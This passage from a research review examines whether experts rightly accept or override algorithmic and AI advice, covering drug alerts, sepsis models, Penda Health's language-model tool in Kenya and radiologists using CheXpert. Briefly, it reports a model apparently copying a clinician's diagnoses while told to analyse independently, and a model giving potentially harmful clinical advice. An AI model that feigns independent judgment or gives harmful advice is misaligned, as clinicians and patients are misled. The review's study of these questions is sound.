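where E is the person's typical error and A is the adviser's. Equally good judges should split the difference. If the algorithm's typical error is half the expert's, it deserves a weight of 80%, and the expert's own view still deserves 20%. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 others, which warranted a weight of nearly 100%. People gave it 34%. They gave a single person's advice only about a quarter, though it deserved half. So these people appreciated the algorithm more than a human adviser and still showed algorithm aversion.

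Logg and colleagues asked 301 lay people and 70 professionals in American national security to make forecasts about Tesla's sales, sanctions over cyberattacks and Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was said to come from an algorithm or from other people. When the advice was labelled "algorithm", their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay people, who followed it more. The professionals seemed reluctant to take any advice, rather than particularly averse to machines.

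The evidence on accuracy is thin because it comes from only three forecasts. The advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that were later imposed. The professionals also had no information about the algorithm's past accuracy, so they had to guess how much weight to give its advice.

### Experience improves judgment and increases distrust

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury (2022) argue that experience makes people resist advice more, but also helps them recognise it when it is good. They studied 154 computer support workers at a large Indian technology company who volunteered to try a new tool. The tool matched each reported problem to a list of likely solutions from a library of about 7,000, and its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Most workers worked on four problems by hand and the same four with the tool.

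Only workers with a moderate amount of experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it. The least experienced solved fewer, and the most experienced solved about the same number. Both groups often set aside problems for which the tool had suggested the right solution.

Novices and veterans seem to have set problems aside for different reasons. The problems that novices set aside took colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones novices attempted, which suggests that novices gave up when they could not judge the tool's suggestion. The problems that veterans set aside were no harder than the ones they attempted. Success on attempted problems rose with experience, so veterans were able to use the tool when they chose to.

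In interviews, the veterans said they understood how the company's systems depended on one another and felt responsible if a suggested fix brought down an important server. "We cannot blindly run the executor script," one said. The experiment counted solved problems and gave no credit for preventing such a failure. The organisers had also made sure, without telling the workers, that the right solution was always on the list. Setting a problem aside was therefore always a missed opportunity in the experiment, though it might sometimes be wise at work. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, and workers at different levels received different problems, although the pattern held within a single level.

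### Ignoring a score and never using one

Experts can also see an algorithm's score and barely respond to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at a selective American university using two models that predicted admission about equally well. The models were trained on applications from slightly different years, and they gave different scores on a ten-point scale to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

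If the officers relied on the score, showing them the higher of the models' scores should have raised an applicant's chance of admission. When the models disagreed, about 4.4% of applicants got in if the officers saw the higher score, compared with about 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the data do not rule out an increase of about one point, which would matter to applicants with a 4% chance. Because the officers saw only one score for each applicant, the experiment tested whether an arbitrary difference between models sways them, not how they respond to a warning that a score is uncertain.

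This evidence does not show that the admissions officers were averse to the algorithm. The models predicted what officers at the same university would decide, using files that lacked recommendation letters. An officer who has read the whole application has little reason to defer to a prediction of what officers usually decide. There is also no agreed standard for a correct admissions decision, so nobody can say whether the officers would have chosen better by following the score.

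Scientists may never get far enough with an AI system to judge its advice. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (*It is there, and you need it*, 2024) interviewed five software developers and five doctoral students at a research centre that collected more data than people could analyse by hand. The students needed the centre's AI software, but several struggled to install it or understand its instructions, and one called installation "absolute hell". Some were embarrassed to ask for help, while developers assumed that anyone who needed help would ask. The students were also reluctant to spend weeks learning a program without knowing whether it suited their data.

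Ten interviews at one centre are too few to establish how common such problems are, but they show that low use is poor evidence of distrust. Publishing better accuracy figures, for example, would not have helped a student who couldn't open the program.

### When distrust is reasonable

It is fair to call participants biased if they watched a model beat them and then bet on themselves, but those participants were students and online volunteers, not experts. The national security professionals had no track record to judge by, and nobody had told the support workers that the tool was right about 90% of the time. None of these experiments shows experts rejecting a system after seeing it outperform them in their own field.

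An expert who has not seen an AI system's track record has to guess how accurate it is. Caution is sensible at first, especially if a bad recommendation could be expensive, but it becomes harder to justify once the expert has seen the system do well on similar cases. A chemist may still reasonably doubt that a model's success with one family of molecules will carry over to another.

Experts can also reasonably reject advice because they would be blamed for an error, which may have been true of the veteran support workers. Or they may have another goal. Lee and colleagues describe research on judges in Virginia who gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. The judges may have believed the scores but thought that young people deserved leniency anyway.

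Some distrust is also justified. According to Lee and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare call screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. An average rejection rate would not show this skill, because it counts sound and mistaken rejections together.

All of these experiments used statistical models or narrow software tools, so they don't show how experts treat advice from current language models. A language model can explain its recommendation and answer objections, which might reduce aversion or make bad advice more persuasive. Laboratories also replace their models often, and one version's track record may be a poor guide to the next version's performance.

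A related study, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), asked language models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. The models rated the humans higher, by an average of 21 points for smaller models and 16 for larger ones. They rated an "expert algorithm" above a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" below it. These ratings are not direct evidence about human experts, but they matter to a laboratory that uses one AI system to screen another's proposals, since the screening system might mark down a good idea because of its source.

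## Are clinicians right when they override alerts and risk scores?

Hospitals have a large record of experts rejecting a computer's advice in their own field, because ordering software logs the warnings that doctors dismiss. This software is a form of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or suggestions about a particular patient. Much of it is far simpler than the AI systems that propose molecules. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against rules. It might look for a recorded allergy, an interaction with another of the patient's drugs, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. If a rule matches, the software warns the doctor, who must cancel the order, change it or override the warning.

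Doctors override most of these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates between 46% and 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that rates have stayed high for two decades and that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Simple counts can be too low, because some physicians drop an order after an alert and later enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many did this, so it counted any identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

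Clinicians override drug alerts more often when the patient has already taken the drug or a similar one. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts issued between 2020 and 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept a drug interaction alert were about 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

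Doctors often have good reason to override an alert about a drug the patient has already taken without trouble. But past prescriptions are usually in the patient's file, so the doctor may be using a recorded fact that the rule leaves out rather than private information.

### What reviewers thought of the overrides

Researchers assess whether clinicians were right to override alerts by having pharmacists or physicians read patients' files and judge each override against written criteria. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 82,889, according to HealthExec's *Study*, a trade-press summary. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. In a later study by Nanji and colleagues of inpatients at a 793-bed hospital, about 60% were appropriate. Wong and colleagues had two pharmacists review 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units in 2016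 and 2017, and the pharmacists judged 82% appropriate.

The averages hide large differences between types of alert. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

| Type of alert | Outpatients (Nanji) | Inpatients (Nanji) | Intensive care (Wong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
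| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |

Doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts. In the intensive care study, many of these alerts concerned paracetamol. Most of the patients had a recorded allergy to a pill that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and the software could not tell which ingredient had caused the reaction.

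The figures for kidney alerts range from 2% to 88%, and differences in doctors' skill are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in intensive care concerned potassium, magnesium and similar supplements, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital had recently bought commercial software that produced about five times as many alerts as its old in-house system, which did not issue alerts about these supplements. Under the old system, reviewers had judged only 27% of kidney overrides in intensive care appropriate. Better software can therefore make doctors look worse, because once it stops issuing pointless warnings, a larger share of the remaining overrides are mistakes.

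The results also depend on who judges the overrides and what criteria they use. Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* approved of 68% of 496 interaction overrides, although they had sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. In Nanji's outpatient study, which covered the same years, 2009 to 2011, reviewers approved of 12% of interaction overrides. Poly and colleagues found that two reviewers in the same study usually agree closely, but this does not show that their criteria are right, because both reviewers apply the same ones.

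Under many criteria, an override also counts as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor", fits the guidelines, but these reasons vary in quality. In another reviewed study, when doctors dismissed an alert as an "inaccurate warning", reviewers agreed in 40 of 48 allergy cases but in none of 15 interaction cases.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether patients came to harm. In the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug after the override, reviewers found 56 possible or definite injuries, only four of them definite. There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, so the pharmacists' judgments seem to identify the riskier overrides. But these figures imply that most injuries followed overrides judged appropriate, because those overrides were far more common.

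Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers defined "injury" and "appropriate override". In 36 of the 56 cases, the injury was an abnormal interval on a heart tracing, which some drugs lengthen. Whether an override was judged appropriate depended partly on the patient's earlier reading of the same interval. Patients who already had a long interval were therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to have an abnormal reading later, whatever the doctor ordered.

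The study cannot show how many injuries the doctors would have prevented by obeying the alerts. Selective labels are a problem here too, because when a doctor cancels a drug, no one can observe whether it would have harmed the patient. And a doctor who overrides an alert and then monitors the patient closely may prevent the injury, which makes the warning look unnecessary.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings may stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. The main cause is that dangerous orders are rare. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. The software flags 9 of the 10 dangerous orders, but also 10% of the 990 harmless ones:

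true alerts = 9  
false alerts = 0.10 × 990 = 99  
share of alerts that are true = 9 / 108 ≈ 8%

A high rate of appropriate overrides does not show that doctors can tell true alerts from false ones. A doctor who overrode all 108 alerts without reading them would be right 92% of the time. To show that doctors can tell the difference, researchers would have to find that the alerts doctors accept are true more often than those they override, but most of these reviews examined only overrides.

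Ignoring the alerts also saves time, but whether that is sensible depends on how serious the possible harm is. A minute's checking is worthwhile for an 8% chance of a fatal allergic reaction but may not be for an 8% chance of mild nausea.

Overriding alerts can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes clinicians who override so routinely that they miss alerts that could prevent harm. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers 4,120 kidney-related alerts, provides some evidence of this. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% on average, while the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, so most of these alerts deserved attention. These results would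 be expected if prescribers had got used to overriding false alerts and then did the same with true ones, though those who received more alerts may also have treated different patients.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by removing false alerts. In the example above, if the software flagged only 2% of harmless orders, there would be about 20 false alerts instead of 99, and nearly a third of all alerts would be true. Some false alerts are easy to find. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment when the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the current admission. A nurse who dismisses it for a patient admitted with a broken hip may well be right.

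### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect with a simple rule. Hospitals now use statistical models that estimate each patient's risk from many measurements, in the hope that doctors will give antibiotics sooner.

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has a widely used sepsis model. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that it identified only 33% of patients with sepsis and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would therefore flag 33 correctly, miss 67 and flag about 242 others by mistake. Doctors would usually be right to dismiss one of its alerts, but they would miss most cases if they relied on it to find sepsis.

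Results look much better for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction. The intensive care review reports a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites. When clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. Patients whose alerts got a prompt response also received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner, according to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*.

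Clinicians were not randomly assigned to answer alerts quickly or slowly, so we can't conclude that leaving alerts unanswered caused deaths. Clinicians may have answered fastest when the sepsis was obvious and easy to treat, and slowest when the patient had several other serious illnesses. A short-staffed ward might be slow to answer alerts and slow at everything else. Leaving an alert unanswered also differs from deliberately overriding it, since the clinician may never have opened it.

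A randomised trial in Thailand avoids some of these problems. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025). This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that clinicians who dismissed an alert were wrong. Evidence of this quality is scarce, as only 3 of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened after a hospital introduced the alerts.

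### Models that learn from the doctor's suspicion

A model can also look accurate because its inputs reflect what the doctor already suspects. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. If the model's inputs include those orders, its risk score can rise because the doctor is worried.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of these 50 and for 60 of the other 950. A model that flags every patient with an order would identify 80% of sepsis cases, and 40% of its alerts would be correct. Both figures are far better than those for Epic's model, but doctors would learn nothing new from the alerts. The model would also miss the 10 sepsis patients among the 900 without orders, and these are the patients doctors most need help finding.

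In this example, the doctor has private information, and the model gets it indirectly from the doctor's test order. The doctor may have noticed, but not recorded, that the patient seemed confused or looked ill. A hospital that compared the model with its doctors might conclude that the model was as good as the doctors, but it would fail if they stopped ordering tests. ExpertTest, the matching test used in the study of bleeding patients, could also mislead if researchers matched patients on test orders, because this would remove much of the doctors' advantage that they were trying to detect.

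Researchers can measure how much a model adds by testing it using only data recorded before the doctor first ordered a culture or an antibiotic. After that point, the doctor may reasonably dismiss even a correct alert, because they are already acting on the same suspicion.

### Overriding a language model in Kenyan clinics

Language models that read clinicians' notes depend even more on what the clinician has noticed. The best evidence on how clinicians respond to these models comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

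In the first version of the system, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had requested advice. In 62% of visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. Clinicians were right to ignore some of the advice, such as when the model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. But in 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given them helpful advice.

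Agweyu and colleagues also concluded that clinicians were more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of the final records (58%) at least partly reflected it. Clinicians used helpful advice to reduce a risk in their original plan in 118 visits, or 22% of the opportunities by the researchers' calculation. At first sight, clinicians showed algorithm aversion towards good advice and automation bias towards bad advice. Automation bias means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants.

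However, the two percentages are not directly comparable. To follow helpful advice, a clinician had to correct a mistake they had already written down. Harmful advice sometimes endorsed the clinician's own mistake, so they could follow it by doing nothing. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions of this sort rather than new dangerous suggestions. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that clinicians tended to keep their original plan whatever the model advised.

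The second version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then leave their decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used 39,849 visits to compare clinicians who had the tool with colleagues for whom it ran silently. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

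Independent physicians reviewed patient records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In records from after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be due to chance. Fewer overrides therefore coincided with fewer errors. But clinicians can clear some red alerts by writing fuller notes, and the physicians were also judging notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Patients in both groups reported similar results. After eight days, 3.8% of those seen by the tool's users did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

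Red signals were associated with errors in treatment but not in the choice of diagnostic tests. Physicians reviewing the records found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment signal and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For diagnostic tests, the figures were 29% and 31%. A clinician would have had good reason to take a red treatment alert seriously, but little reason to change a test because of a red alert. These figures include clinicians who could not see the signals, so they measure how accurate the alerts were, not whether clinicians were right to override them. The reviewing physicians also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error.

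*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified.

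Clinicians refused the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. The panel's main objection seems to have been that clinicians acted on only part of the advice, so the 72% figure is not the share of overrides that were mistakes.

The panel may also have been too harsh, because reviewers who work from records can't see the patient. A clinician might reject a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, or leave out a drug because a child looked much better than the notes suggested. Unless the clinician wrote this down, neither the language model nor the reviewers would know about it, and a sound override would look like a mistake.

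Patient outcomes avoid this problem, but they were also inconclusive. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so their advice might help more.

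The trial measured the effect of offering advice that clinicians could ignore, and unlike the earlier study, it added no incentives to use the tool. It therefore cannot show whether patients would have done better if clinicians had overridden the advice less often. Researchers could investigate that by giving every clinician the tool and coaching a randomly chosen group in using it.

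## Do doctors combine their own information with AI diagnoses correctly?

The physicians who reviewed Penda's records could not always tell whether a clinician lacked information or had it and used it badly. An experiment can separate these problems by controlling what each doctor sees. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists.

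### X-rays with and without the AI

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and received only the image, so the history was information that only the radiologists could have. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to report how likely various abnormalities were, and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

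Radiologists vary widely in skill and charge a lot for their time, so the researchers mostly compared each radiologist with themselves. They used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This measures average effects, but not how a radiologist's view of a particular patient changes.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they could forget their earlier answers.
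- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Forgetting no longer matters here, but every reading with the AI is a second look.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients. To avoid this selective labels problem, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to read every case with the patient's history and estimate the probability of each abnormality. The researchers averaged the five estimates and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%.

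By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the abnormality above a random patient without it, was 0.85. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgment reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgment added useful information.

Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while showing them the history brought their probabilities only 4% closer to the standard. Radiologists did respond to the AI, moving their predictions about 18% closer to its own, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Seeing the AI's predictions also made radiologists more accurate when they would otherwise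 have been unsure, and less accurate when they would otherwise have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Extra information never makes someone who reasons perfectly do worse on average, because they can ignore it if it is useless. The radiologists must therefore have used the predictions wrongly.

### The updating equation

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning in terms of odds. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or 1/3. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is in patients with the abnormality than in patients without it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the researchers allow each part to have its own weight:

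log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

The "own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI. L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. The weight b measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI, and d measures how strongly they hold to their own view.

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the right value of L. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own judgment. The paper calls this automation neglect, and it resembles the algorithm aversion described earlier. If b is larger than d, the radiologist shows automation bias.

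The right value of L is hard to find because the AI's prediction comes from the same X-ray that the radiologist has just read. L should measure only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence counts some of the information in the X-ray twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

They fitted several versions of the equation to cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted much better than those in which they allow for it, and gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With b = 0.26, an AI prediction that is 16 times as common in patients with the abnormality as in patients without it affects the radiologist as though it were only about twice as common, since 16 to the power 0.26 is about 2.

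Part of that discount could be sensible, because a radiologist who knew about the overlap would also give the AI less weight than if its evidence were new. But the right discount varies from case to case, so no single weight is right for all of them. When the researchers fitted a version of their model that allows for the overlap, the AI's weight was still only 0.53.

### How double counting misleads a doctor who was right

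Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, so the odds that a patient has it start at 1/4. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with the abnormality and 20% of those without it, so seeing the shadow multiplies the odds by 4. The patient's history mentions no cough or fever. Such a history is three times as common in patients without the abnormality, so it divides the odds by 3.

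radiologist's own odds = 1/4 × 4 × 1/3 = 1/3, or 25%

The radiologist concludes that the abnormality is probably absent, and suppose that this is right. The AI has responded to the same shadow and knows nothing of the history, so its odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, and it reports 50%. That would be useful to somebody who had not seen the X-ray. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the correct answer is still 25%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence multiplies by 4 again:

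odds with double counting = 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, or 57%

With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the error is smaller:

odds with estimated weights = (1/3)^0.88 × 4^0.26 ≈ 0.55, or 35%

Even this smaller error could change the decision. The participants' choices implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability is above one third. This radiologist would not have ordered a follow-up at 25% but would at 35%, so the error leads to an unnecessary follow-up.

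The example also shows how an uncertain AI prediction can do harm. A report of 50% is well above the starting figure of 20%, so it leads the radiologist to raise their estimate, even though it sounds noncommittal. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI reported between 20% and 60%, although a perfect reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

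Underweighting alone could not have caused this. A radiologist who allows for the overlap but trusts the AI too little adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, losing some of the benefit without doing harm. In the example, underweighting even limits the damage from double counting. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore backfire, unless they also learned to consider whether its diagnosis reflected anything they had not already seen.

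### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

The researchers then worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI would read every X-ray first, and its prediction would determine who decides. They counted the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 for a radiologist's time.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that the abnormality was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, but when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. Most cases should therefore go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

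This conclusion depends on how radiologists reason now. If they combined the evidence perfectly, far more cases should go to radiologists using the AI. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. A later analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

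Under such a policy, radiologists neither accept nor reject the AI's advice, because they don't see it before deciding. The drawback is that no radiologist checks the cases the AI decides alone. The AI doesn't have the patient's history, so it can't take an alarming history into account when the X-ray looks clear.

The numbers apply less directly today because CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only images, whereas current models can also use the patient's history. That should increase the share of cases an AI can decide alone. It would also increase the overlap between the AI's information and the doctor's, so double counting could become a bigger problem for doctors who still see the AI's advice.

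The study's other limit is that it treated the opinion of five radiologists as the truth. If the AI detected something they missed, the study counted the detection as an error, so an AI can't appear more accurate than the expert consensus. The main findings held under other definitions of the truth, including one limited to clear-cut cases, but those definitions also relied on radiologists' opinions.

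### Do human-AI combinations usually disappoint?

Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a human and an AI together do better than either alone. The radiologists did not achieve it, and their result was not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

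That comparison is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its software will do better. The combinations usually beat humans alone. According to MIT Sloan, they also tended to succeed where humans were better than the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content rather than making decisions. Where the AI was better, letting a human make the final decision tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

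A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when an AI is wrong. If so, giving a human the final say will become less useful on tasks where AI overtakes people, unless the human has information the AI lacks. But an average over so many tasks is weak evidence about any one of them, and the experiments predate nearly all work with current language models.

Doctors don't have to combine the diagnoses themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AIs, because humans and AIs made different mistakes. This fits the older research on formulas and the radiology experiment, where a formula combined the radiologists' judgments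 with the AI's predictions better than the radiologists did.

### Doctors with language models

CheXpert gave the radiologists only a probability. A language model can also explain its diagnosis, which might help a doctor see what the diagnosis is based on. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 50 physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

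Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed.

Everything known about each patient was in the written case, so the physicians had no private information to weigh against the model's advice. They may have failed to give the model the whole case, asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The 92% figure is imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases.

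Everett, Bunning and colleagues later used the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, but with a more structured exchange between clinician and AI. They gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that produced its own analysis, compared it with the clinician's and listed where the two disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional sources alone, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

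Better presentation therefore seems to recover most of the benefit that was missing from the first trial's results. The unaided scores came from clinicians who answered before seeing the AI and then revised their answers to the same cases, so some of their improvement might have come from a second look. A second look can't explain the high scores of the clinicians who saw the AI first.

Everett and colleagues also found a new source of double counting. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did. The model seems to have copied ideas from the clinician's answer, even though it was instructed to analyse the case separately. A clinician who takes the model's agreement as confirmation is therefore partly counting their own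 opinion twice. A hospital could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

More recent evidence suggests that physicians reject some good AI advice and are misled by some bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and resisted its answer 65% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because the first situation was more common than the second.

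Citations made the physicians more willing to accept both kinds of advice:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and adopted the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

Physicians rarely gave up a correct answer when the AI's advice had no supporting citation, but when it had one, they gave up correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, so the wrong advice they counted as supported may have been more plausible than the rest. Even so, a citation that appears to support an answer is weak protection against a model's mistakes.

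Experience may also matter less once doctors can see a model's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Senior specialists did better than recently qualified physicians at first, but the two groups did not differ significantly after seeing the model's suggestions. With seven physicians at each level, the study could have missed a real difference. It also used written cases, which leave out anything a specialist might notice by examining the patient.

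Both randomised trials used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's later o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of internists scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. In August 2026 the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

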